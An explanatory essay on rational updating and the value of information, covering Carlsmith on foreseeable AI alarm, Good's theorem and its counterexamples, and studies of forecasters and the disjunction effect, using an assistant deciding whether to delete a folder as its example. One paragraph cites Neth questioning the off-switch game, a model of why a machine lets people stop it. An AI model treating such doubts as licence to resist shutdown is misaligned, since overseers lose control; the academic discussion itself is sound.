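Sometimes you can predict the *average* result of thinking longer, and then it makes sense to update now. If your first guess at how long a job will take is usually half the figure you get after listing the steps, you can double the guess without making the list.

People also take time to absorb evidence they already have. The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person could change their credence in an AI catastrophe by a percentage point most weeks. People often move in larger jumps, partly because they only occasionally work out a new number. A jump can therefore reflect months of news that the person had seen but not yet thought through.

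### Foreseeable alarm about AI

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay about a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. When an impressive new AI system comes out, many people become more worried that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. That reaction makes sense for people who didn't expect such rapid progress. But anyone who did expect it, and who can foresee being much more frightened by the next system, should already be more worried.

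His main example concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". In advance, you guess that your credence in catastrophe would be 20% if it is scary smart and 10% if it is less impressive. But when you actually see a scary smart model, your credence will be 50%.

| GPT-6 is | Chance | Credence you predict | Credence you will have |
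|---|---|---|---|
| Scary smart | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Less impressive | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.18 | 0.42 |

If you trust your later reaction, your probability should be 42% now, not 18%. You will probably still become more worried, but only by 8 percentage points.

Carlsmith thinks he made a mistake of this kind in an earlier report. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. This implied that, faced with machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. When he considered this, he realized without any new evidence that he would be far more frightened than that.

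Carlsmith attributes the gap to the difference between a considered credence and a gut feeling. A recruit may predict that the trenches will be horrible and that some friends will die, and still be shocked on arrival. Carlsmith expected language models to improve quickly, yet felt surprised when he used them. He also felt more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation after reading about an experiment that put 25 AI characters in a simulated town. A friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, and he had agreed. If you were nearly sure that you would see something, seeing it should barely change your beliefs, however vivid it is.

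Carlsmith doesn't always trust a frightened later self over a calm present one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but has no reason to believe it beforehand. With AI, he tends to trust his later self, because that self will have seen more and because he thinks some things are hard to grasp until you are close to them. He would also trust a later self who turned out to be *less* afraid.

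That is a judgment about one person's reliability, and other people may reasonably judge themselves differently. Briggs's correction shows how much your current credence depends on this judgment. Suppose you expect to be at 50% after meeting a scary smart model, but think that 15 of those points will be panic. Then you should use 35% for that case, which makes your credence now 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30. If you think the whole difference will be panic, 18% was right.

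According to Carlsmith, if you trust your later judgment, you should give at most a 1/x chance to your credence ever growing by a factor of x. Someone at 1% should think it at most 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad had suggested a probability of one in five million, and someone who holds that credence should give at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance to ever seeing evidence that takes them to 0.2%. The limit also applies to someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe, who should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

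A steady rise or fall can still be rational, as it was in the search for the key. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) applies this point to forecasting, arguing that a rational forecast need not move up and down at random. Questions with deadlines are a clear example. If a war has a 1% chance of starting in each month of the year, the chance that it starts this year is 11.4% at the start of January and 10.5% after one quiet month. The forecast will almost certainly fall slightly each month.

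Lewis argues that such drift is also normal without a deadline, as long as you expect to learn more and aren't starting from 50%. In early 2022, someone who thought Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election as French president should have expected that the next piece of news would probably favor him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news, which would be more surprising, might lower it to 54%.

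Carlsmith accepts this, and credits discussions with Lewis and Abram Demski. He adds that even people who think a catastrophe unlikely may rationally expect to become more worried for a while. In an example he borrows from the AI researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so after one mile. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate of the risk should then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and carries a small risk should expect to grow more worried as it approaches. But a passenger who sees no sign and raises their estimate to 50% has either learned something else or misjudged the danger before.

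You can't tell from one person's steadily rising worry whether they are reasoning badly. Lewis recommends checking many forecasts against what happened. If someone's first forecasts match the outcomes but their later ones are consistently too timid, they are probably reacting too slowly to the news. A commenter on the post replied that a steady trend is still some evidence of slow updating, since slow updating is common and produces such trends more often than good reasoning does.

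Moving to a more confident belief before others do can also make forecasts less accurate. Lewis imagines ten events to which well-informed people give a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. A forecaster who said 99% every time gets a worse Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts, than the people who said 90% (0.196 against 0.180). Yet opinion will have moved toward this forecaster nine times out of ten, so they may seem to have been ahead of everyone else.

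Carlsmith also warns against taking old numbers too seriously. He imagines someone who has to state the probability that the next president will be a potato, and who says one in 10⁵⁰, then a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the 1/x limit, the chance of such a rise was at most one in ten billion. But neither number came from careful thought, so the first is no reason to reject the second. Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after he published it. He isn't sure whether new evidence justified the increase or his 2021 estimate was simply wrong. If it was wrong, he thinks it best to say "oops" and change the number.

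## How is the value of a question calculated, and when is it zero?

To someone who has to act, a question is worth the difference between two expected utilities: what they expect if they choose after hearing the answer, and what they expect if they choose now. Decision theorists call this difference the *value of information*. To calculate it, you find the best act after each possible answer, average the expected utilities of those acts by how probable the answers are, and subtract the expected utility of the best act now:

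Value of asking = Σ P(e) × max EU(a|e) − max EU(a)

The letter e stands for an answer, and Σ means "add up over all the answers". EU(a) is the expected utility of act a now, EU(a|e) is its expected utility after you hear e, and max means the highest expected utility among the acts.

In the original folder example, the owner says yes with probability 0.80, and deletion is then worth 5. After a no, or without asking, the assistant's best choice is to leave the folder alone, which is worth 0. So the question is worth 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 0 − 0 = 4. If the owner never said yes carelessly, the assistant would delete only unwanted folders, which are 72% of the total, and gain 10 each time. The question would then be worth 7.2.

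### From Ramsey to Howard

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in a note from the 1920s, first published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), that finding out whether a proposition is true always increases the value you can expect, unless the proposition is irrelevant. In his setup you can adjust your action by any small amount, as you might adjust the size of a bet, so even a slight change of credence is useful. But the assistant can only delete the folder or leave it, so a change in its credence that doesn't cross the threshold for deletion is worth nothing.

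Several people reached similar results before Ramsey's note was known. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician who had probably read another of Ramsey's unpublished papers on a visit to Cambridge. Leonard Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of sampling in 1961. People usually cite the proof in a three-page note that I. J. Good published in 1967.

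Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, turned the idea into a practical method in a 1966 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). In his example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the company's cost, the lowest rival bid, or both.

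| What the clairvoyant reveals | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | – |
| The company's own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. The company can act on the rival bid directly, by bidding just below it whenever the contract looks profitable at that price. Knowing both is also worth slightly more than the sum of the values of knowing each alone. If the company already knows the rival bid, learning its own cost is worth 2/96 instead of 1/96, because without knowing the cost it would win some contracts at a loss and pass up some profitable ones.

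Real experts are less reliable than clairvoyants, so these figures are upper limits on what the company should pay anyone for advice. If a perfect answer would be worth less than it costs to ask, you don't need to work out how reliable the real answer would be.

All these values are averages. In a 1967 sequel, Howard calculated that the company has a 7/32 chance of making less profit if it learns its own cost than if it doesn't. Usually this happens because the company learns that its cost is low and reduces its bid to improve its chances, when the original bid would have won anyway.

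### Good's theorem

Good proved that free information never lowers your expected utility. Call the best act now a*.

1. EU(a*) = Σ P(e) × EU(a*|e)
2. For every answer e, max EU(a|e) ≥ EU(a*|e)
3. So Σ P(e) × max EU(a|e) ≥ Σ P(e) × EU(a*|e) = EU(a*)

Line 1 is the averaging rule again, applied to an act's expected utility instead of a credence. If you are going to do a* whatever you hear, its expected utility today is the average of what it will be after each answer. Line 2 holds because a* is still available after the answer, so the best act then is at least as good. Line 3 comes from multiplying line 2 by the probability of each answer and adding the results. Its left side is the expected utility of asking first and its right side is the expected utility of choosing now, so the difference can't be negative. It is zero only if a* would still be a best act after every answer you might hear.

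Schwarz explains in the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that choosing now gives you the maximum of an average, while choosing later gives you the average of the maxima, which is never smaller.

You can also see the theorem in a graph. The curve shows the best expected value you can get without asking, at each credence from 0 to 1. For the assistant, it is flat at 0 as long as leaving the folder alone is the better act, then turns upward at the threshold for deletion. Any such curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never passes below it. Each possible answer would move you to a point on the curve, and by the averaging rule the credences at those points, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to your present credence. The weighted average of the points' heights is therefore at least the curve's height at your present credence, and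 the difference is the value of the answer.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, used this picture to reduce Good's argument to its essentials. Choosing later is at least as good as choosing now, as long as you treat your later self as an expert in the way van Fraassen's reflection principle requires. This holds whether your beliefs change because of an experiment, a conversation or an hour of quiet thought. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, had already extended the result to evidence that leaves you unsure what you observed, such as a reply over a bad phone line.

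Skyrms also wrote, "If you know where you're going, you're already there," which is very close to LessWrong's later slogan about destinations. He was describing deliberation, which has a point only if you are unsure where it will lead.

### When a predictable answer is worth the most

Suppose the folder is harder to replace, so the loss from a wrong deletion is 100 instead of 40. Suppose also that this owner always answers truthfully. Let p be the probability the assistant assigns to the owner wanting the folder deleted.

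If the assistant asks, it deletes the folder after a yes and leaves it after a no, so its expected utility is 10p. If it doesn't ask, deleting the folder has an expected utility of 10p − 100(1 − p) and leaving it has 0. Deleting it is better than leaving it when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

If p is below that threshold, the assistant would leave the folder alone without asking, so the question is worth 10p, the expected gain from discovering a useful deletion. If p is above it, the assistant would delete the folder without asking, so the question is worth 100(1 − p), the expected loss avoided by preventing a bad deletion. The value is always the smaller of those two numbers.

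| Credence that deletion is wanted | Best act without asking | Value of a truthful answer | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Leave | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | Leave | 5 | 1 |
| 10/11 | Either | 9.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | Delete | 5 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | Delete | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | Delete | 0 | 0 |

The question is worth the most when the assistant is 91% sure of a yes, and its value is the same at 95% as at 50%. So a fairly predictable answer can be more valuable than a completely unpredictable one. When a yes is likely, the assistant loses little by not asking only if the rare no wouldn't have prevented much harm.

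The question's value always peaks at the threshold for acting, where the two acts look equally good. The threshold moves closer to 1 as the loss from a mistake grows. If a wrong deletion loses 10,000, the question is worth the most when the assistant is 99.9% sure that the owner will say yes. It is then worth almost as much as a successful deletion, which is worth 10.

### Bits and stakes

The last column of the table shows the *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about what the owner wants. Information gain and the value of the answer can rank questions in opposite orders. Credences of 0.05 and 0.95 are equally uncertain, so a truthful answer brings 0.29 bits in either case. But the answer is worth ten times as much at 0.95 as at 0.05, because at 0.95 the assistant is about to delete something.

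Howard's 1966 paper opens with the example of two equally likely events: losing all your money in the stock market and having whale steak for supper. Learning that either will happen gives you the same amount of information in Claude Shannon's sense. Shannon designed his measure for communication, where only the probabilities of messages count. Howard argued that no theory based on probabilities alone could measure how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because such a theory ignores the consequences.

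An answer that may be careless can carry more information than a truthful one and still be worth less. With the original hundred folders, 8 of which got a careless yes, the reply reduces the assistant's uncertainty about the owner's wishes by about 0.48 bits. But if a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 100, the reply is worth nothing. A yes raises the assistant's credence that the owner wants the folder deleted only to 0.90, just short of the threshold of 0.91, so the assistant will leave the folder alone whatever the owner says. A truthful answer at a credence of 0.99 carries only a sixth as many bits but is worth 1.

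A system that asks whichever question yields the most bits may therefore ask many questions that don't matter and skip the one that does. Counting bits is still reasonable when you don't yet know what decisions you will face, as in much basic research. It also correctly assigns no value to a question whose answer gives you no information about anything relevant, since that answer can't help you choose.

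### Three ways for a question to be worthless

The formula implies that an answer you are certain to receive has no value as information. If P(e) is 1, the sum has a single term. Hearing e changes none of your credences, so every act looks as good afterwards as it did before, and the two halves of the formula are equal.

A question is also worthless if no answer would change what you do, as with the folder of tax records. This can also happen when mistakes do little harm. Suppose the computer keeps a backup of every deleted folder, so a wrong deletion does no harm. Deleting is then worth 10 or 0, and leaving is worth 0, so the assistant can't do better than delete. At a credence of 0.5, the owner's reply would give one full bit of information, but its value is 10 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 0. Skyrms notes that, with only two possible answers, a free answer has no value in just two cases: you are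 already certain of it, or both answers lead to the same act.

Finally, an answer can have some value, but less than the loss caused by asking. If an interruption is a loss of 2 for the owner, the assistant should ask only when its credence is between 0.20 and 0.98. At 0.99 it should delete the folder and accept a 1% chance of losing 100, since asking would lose 2 to save an average of 1. Someone who treated all information as free and always accepted more might never act. Skyrms imagines an agent who can always get more free information and put off the decision a little longer. Good's theorem seems to justify each delay, but the agent never chooses anything. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, so it doesn't apply to a plan under which the agent may never choose.

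Each case has a different remedy. If the owner says yes to everything, the assistant needs a better way to find out what the owner wants. If no answer would change what the assistant does, it can act without asking. If asking takes too much time or attention, it can ask about fifty folders at once, or make a backup so it doesn't need to ask.

A question that is worthless for one decision may still help with another, so it makes sense to check the answer's other uses before dismissing the question. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves that every possible source of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second with a separate decision added. For example, the owner's reply about the backed-up folder is worthless for deciding whether to delete the folder. But suppose the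 assistant must also decide whether to erase the backup, which gains 2 if the owner doesn't want the folder and loses 50 otherwise. If the assistant's credence that the owner doesn't want the folder is 0.72, a truthful reply is worth 1.44 for that decision.

A question that is worthless alone can also be useful when combined with another. In the example of the hundred owners, the reply was worth nothing when a wrong deletion meant a loss of 100. Suppose that after a yes the assistant asks "Are you sure?", and half of the careless owners now notice their mistake. Out of a hundred folders, 76 get two yeses, and the owners want 72 of those deleted. That is about 95%, enough to justify deletion, and the pair of questions is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 3.2. An assistant that calculated the value of each question separately would miss this gain, because it would never ask the first one.

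### When looking changes the situation

Good's theorem proves that you should never turn down free information, but only under certain assumptions, each of which can fail.

According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), learning is free only if it changes nothing but your credences, leaving your options and utilities as they were. Learning that takes no money or time can fail this condition. Skyrms illustrates such a failure with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. He learns that the match was dry, but he no longer has the option of using it.

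Schwarz gives a gentler example. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you prefer the novel because of the suspense. If you found out who the villain is before choosing, you would rather read the biography. A commenter replied that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one, which would mean that the information took away one of your options. On that description the theorem still holds, but only because the information was not free.

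Your acts can also be evidence about the state of the world, even when they don't affect it. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Someone who is good at predicting such choices has put the million in the opaque box only if they predicted that you would take it alone. *Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how good the news of your choosing them would be, so taking only the opaque box ranks higher.

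Now suppose you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictions are as accurate for people with this option as for anyone else. If you look, you will take both boxes whatever you see, because that clearly gets you an extra $1,000. But people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, looking has an expected value of $101,000, and taking only the opaque box without looking has an expected value of $900,000, so an evidential decision theorist refuses to look even when looking is free.

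*Causal decision theory* counts only what your act would bring about. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds on this theory, but Schwarz disagrees. In his counterexample, a reliable predictor has guessed whether you will look out of the window to see if it is raining. If the predictor guessed that you would look, a black box contains $1 and a white box is empty. If the predictor guessed that you wouldn't, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. You think the two guesses are equally likely.

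If you don't look, you will take the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If you look, you will become confident that the predictor expected you to look, and you will take the black box. But looking can't change what is already in the boxes, so by your present estimate there is only a 50% chance that the black box holds the dollar, and its expected value is $0.50. Looking hurts you because of the belief you form when you see yourself look, and the weather is irrelevant.

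Few people meet predictors like these, but games between ordinary people can have a similar effect, because others may respond to what they think you know. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's guarantee doesn't hold in such settings. For example, two farmers may be happy to insure each other against a bad harvest. If one gets a reliable forecast before they make the deal and the other learns that he has it, the deal may fall through, leaving both worse off.

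### Evidence that overlaps

The proof, like the averaging rule, assumes that the things you might learn form a partition. A small example shows how much can go wrong if they don't.

A dial points to 1, 2 or 3, each with the same probability. A quick glance is enough to tell 1 from 3 but not to tell neighboring numbers apart. If the dial points to 1, you learn that it is at 1 or 2. If it points to 3, you learn that it is at 2 or 3. If it points to 2, you can't rule anything out. Your credence in 2 therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if the dial is at 1 or 3, and stays at 1/3 if it is at 2.

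Someone offers you a bet that wins 3 if the dial is at 2 and loses 2 otherwise. Before the glance, the bet's expected utility is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3, so you would decline. After the glance, you will accept if your credence that the dial is at 2 is 1/2, which happens only when you are going to lose. The free glance therefore has an expected utility of 2/3 × −2, or about −1.33.

You could avoid this by noticing that you had ruled nothing out, which happens only when the dial is at 2. Your possible observations would then form a partition, and you would know from the glance when to bet. So the example works only if you can't always tell what your evidence is, as externalists about evidence believe. Schwarz argues that the assumption of a partition is unrealistic for a more ordinary reason. When you learn the plot of a novel, you also learn that you know it, and that fact isn't one of the possible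 plots.

### Caution about risk and vague credences

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* utility theory, people may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. You start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

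*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) shows how this can make information harmful. In its example, you hold one of a hundred equally likely tickets and must choose between two lotteries.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky lottery | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the safe lottery is worth 1,000. The risky one has a 99% chance of at least $1,000 and a 10% chance of another $1,000. When the probabilities are squared, it is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so you prefer the safe lottery.

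Before choosing, you can find out for free whether your ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky lottery has a 10/11 chance of paying $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 even with squared weights, so you will switch to it. If your ticket is one of the others, both lotteries pay $1,000. Looking first therefore gives you the same prospects as choosing the risky lottery now. You value those prospects at 990.1, so you would give up as much as 9.9 to avoid looking.

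Someone who maximizes expected utility doesn't have this problem. They value the risky lottery at 1,090 from the beginning, and looking doesn't change their choice.

The trouble arises if you hold ticket 1, because the information is then true but leads you to give up $1,000 for nothing. Almost any useful evidence has some chance of misleading you in this way. For an expected utility maximizer, the benefits always make up for that risk, but Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) shows that for some cautious people they may not. You could avoid this problem by deciding on the safe lottery in advance and sticking to it whatever you learned. Campbell-Moore and Salow assume that you can't, and that you will do whatever seems best at the time.

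People with little evidence may not have exact credences. Some philosophers represent their state of mind with a range, such as 0.1 to 0.9. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such people under the plausible existing rules for how they should decide.

It can fail in the following case. A friend has tossed a fair coin and offers you a bet that wins 12 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The bet is worth 1 to you, so you would take it. You also know very little about some unrelated claim, and your credence in it is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Your friend knows whether the claim is true, and offers to tell you whether it has the same truth value as "the coin landed heads".

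If your friend says they match, your credence in heads becomes the same as your credence in the claim, which is 0.1 to 0.9. If your friend says they differ, it becomes one minus that, which is also 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose you are cautious and judge a bet by its lowest expected utility across the range. The bet is then worth 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.8, so you will refuse it after either answer, even though you now think it is worth taking. You still pass van Fraassen's weaker test, since your present credence of 0.5 lies inside the later range.

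### Doubt about your own reasoning

Line 2 of Good's proof assumes that after you get the answer, you will choose the act that you now consider best given that answer. So you have to be certain that you will conditionalize correctly, and it isn't enough that you will in fact do so.

Suppose that a wrong deletion has a utility of −100 in the example of the hundred owners. A yes justifies a credence of only 0.90, so deleting the folder after a yes has an expected utility of −1, and the assistant should leave it alone. But if there is a probability ε that the assistant will take the yes at face value and delete the folder, asking has an expected utility of −0.8ε, because a yes arrives 80% of the time. The question can't help, and it does harm on average if ε is above zero.

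Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even a useful answer can be worth refusing. In a slightly adapted version of his example, Ann is going to bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased, and she doesn't know which way. She can bet 1 at even odds on either side, make a reckless bet that wins 2 if she is right and loses 10 if she is wrong, or not bet. If she has to choose now, she can't expect to gain anything.

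Seeing the first toss would help. If it lands heads, the probability of heads on the second toss becomes 2/3, and the modest bet on heads is worth 1/3. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact, become 95% confident of heads and make the reckless bet. At the correct probability of 2/3, that bet is worth −2. Tails works the same way, so the value of seeing the first toss is

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε.

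This is positive if ε is below 1/7 and negative if it is above. Someone with a one-in-five chance of overreacting should choose without looking, because looking would be worth about −0.13.

Neth thinks this kind of doubt explains some sensible habits. Teachers grade without seeing students' names because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier work. Investors avoid checking their shares every day because they might read too much into small changes. In many such cases, people seem to worry that they will overreact, though you could also explain these habits by saying that people dislike bad news or don't maximize expected utility.

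The example also matters for a dispute about decision theory. Critics of Buchak's theory and of imprecise credences have often argued that a good theory should never recommend avoiding free information, and that ordinary expected utility theory passes this test. Neth replies that it passes only for people who are certain of their own future reasoning, and that nobody has good grounds for such certainty. So the other theories can't be ruled out just because they sometimes recommend avoiding free information.

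The same doubt applies to machines. Exact conditionalization generally takes so much computation that computers often have to approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction. Neth uses these problems, along with the other limits of Good's theorem, to question the off-switch game, a model in which a machine has a reason to let people stop it because it can learn what they want from their decisions. Only testing can show how large ε is for a particular person or program.

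## Do people and language models follow these two rules?

People follow both rules only roughly. In one large set of forecasts about world events, opinions moved about 20% more than they should have. In one experiment, most students offered to pay for an answer that seemed to make no difference to their plans. Language models also break the rule about belief, erring in opposite directions on different tasks.

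### Belief movement and uncertainty

It is hard to tell from a single change of mind whether someone is reasoning well, because you would need to know how strong their evidence was. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a test that needs only the sequence of credences and compares two quantities.

- *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is your credence. It is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2, and it is zero when you are certain either way.
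- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in your credence.

If you conditionalize, your expected movement equals the expected fall in your uncertainty. To see why, suppose an answer will change your credence from p to q. By the averaging rule, E[q] = p.

1. Expected movement is E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2pE[q] + p² = E[q²] − p².
2. The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p².

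The same holds for every later answer, so it holds for the totals. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 → 0.50 → 1 | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 → 0.50 → 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |

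The average movement is 3/16, which is also the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. If you are sure to learn the truth in the end, your expected movement equals your starting uncertainty, however the evidence arrives.

Someone who keeps changing their mind without getting any closer to certainty is therefore probably making a mistake. If you start at 50%, your expected movement can't exceed 1/4, so the chance that your actual movement will exceed 5 is at most 5%. A swing from 40% to 60% adds 0.04, so you would need 125 such swings to reach 5. A more complicated proof lowers the threshold from 5 to 2.07, or about 52 swings.

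The test can't detect predictable changes that start from a credence of 1/2. For a single change from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q), which is zero whenever p is 1/2. Someone who always moved from 1/2 to 3/4 would therefore pass, although their next credence would be completely predictable. The test does detect a tendency for credences that start elsewhere to drift back toward 1/2 or further away from it.

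### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three datasets. For each, they divided total movement by the total fall in uncertainty, so a rational agent should score about 1.

| Source of the credences | Amount of data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a website that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning after each play | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
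| Odds on Betfair, a betting exchange, during sports matches | 286,257 events | 1.046 |

The volunteers' credences moved 20% too much. Nearly two thirds of the volunteers had excess movement individually, and it was a fairly stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Typing numbers carelessly could also produce excess movement, but the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for someone whose real credence was 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausibly large. The organizers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with money at stake might do better.

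The betting odds fit this suspicion. Their score falls to 1.012 without the smallest bets, although it still varies by sport, from 0.99 for basketball to 1.16 for American football. But odds combine the opinions of many people, so individual errors may cancel out.

A score above 1 can come from treating each new piece of evidence as stronger than it is, or from giving too little weight to what you believed before. In a simulation with 20 pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 75% of the time, overweighting the evidence by 15% gave a score of 1.16, and underweighting the earlier belief by just 5% gave 1.14. A score of 1.20 therefore doesn't require gross irrationality, and you can't tell from the score alone which habit is responsible.

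By contrast, the Fangraphs program's estimates move slightly too little. The program looks up how often teams have won from similar positions, and it may use a fact at one moment and ignore it at the next. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, while teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time. If a team leads 2–0 and its opponent then scores, a program that looks only at the current score will lower its estimate from 100% to 75%, ignoring the earlier 2–0 lead.

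Yet the program is *well calibrated*, meaning that teams it gives a 75% chance win about 75% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee passing the movement test, which compares forecasts with one another rather than with outcomes. Someone who remembered only the latest piece of evidence could be perfectly calibrated and still fail the movement test badly, because their credence would never stop jumping around.

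Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This could explain how the volunteers' excess movement fits with the complaint, from the discussion of forecasting trends, that people usually update too slowly. Most days bring only weak evidence about whether a government will fall, so a forecaster could move too much on ordinary days and still be too slow when something important happens.

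### Paying for an answer that changes nothing

The value of a question depends on whether any answer would change your choice. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested whether people see this. They asked students to imagine they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer was about to expire, but for a nonrefundable $5 they could hold the price for two days. One group read that they had passed, another that they had failed, and a third that they would learn the result just before the two days ran out.

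| Exam result | Buy now | Don't buy | Pay $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not known yet | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Students who knew their result made almost the same choices whether they had passed or failed, so the result seems to have had little effect on the decision. Yet twice as many students would pay to wait when they didn't know their result.

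This appears to violate Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If you would prefer an option after learning that something happened, and also after learning that it didn't, you should prefer it before you know. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, suggest that people look for a clear reason to act. Someone who passes can go to Hawaii to celebrate, and someone who fails can go to recover. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet, and may not think through what they would do in each case.

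Some students may have had a good reason to pay. Each student saw only one version, so the percentages don't prove that any particular student would have chosen the same way after either result. Some may have wanted the trip only as a celebration, and others only as a consolation. For them the result would determine whether they bought it, and knowing it first might be worth $5. But these students should be just as keen to wait after thinking about both possibilities in advance. Tversky and Shafir found that people do follow the principle once they are aware of what they would prefer under each outcome, which favors the view that many had not thought it through.

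Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 890 people recruited online, and the effect held up for the holiday problem. Cramer's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.22 in the original study and 0.30 in the replication, according to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

Another of the 1992 problems did not replicate. In it, people imagined having just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to take it again. In the original study, most people would play again if they knew they had won, and most would if they knew they had lost, but fewer than 40% would if they didn't know the result. So there is good evidence that people will pay to delay a choice until an apparently useless answer arrives, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that this kind of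 uncertainty makes people turn down things they would otherwise accept.

Useless answers can also change what people do. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (1998), Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir asked people to act as loan officers. A recent graduate with a good job and a sound credit history had applied for a mortgage, but hadn't paid a credit card debt for three months. When people read that the debt was $5,000, 71% rejected the application. Others read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000, and that they could wait to find out which. Most waited and learned that it was $5,000, and only 21% of them rejected the application.

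For most people the question should have been worthless, since they would reject an applicant who owed $5,000 and had even more reason to reject one who owed $25,000. But after waiting for the answer, they seem to have treated the smaller figure as good news. Some of the gap could come from selection, because people determined to reject the application had no reason to wait. The rest of the effect, if real, is an example of the overreaction that can make free information harmful.

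### When language models think without new evidence

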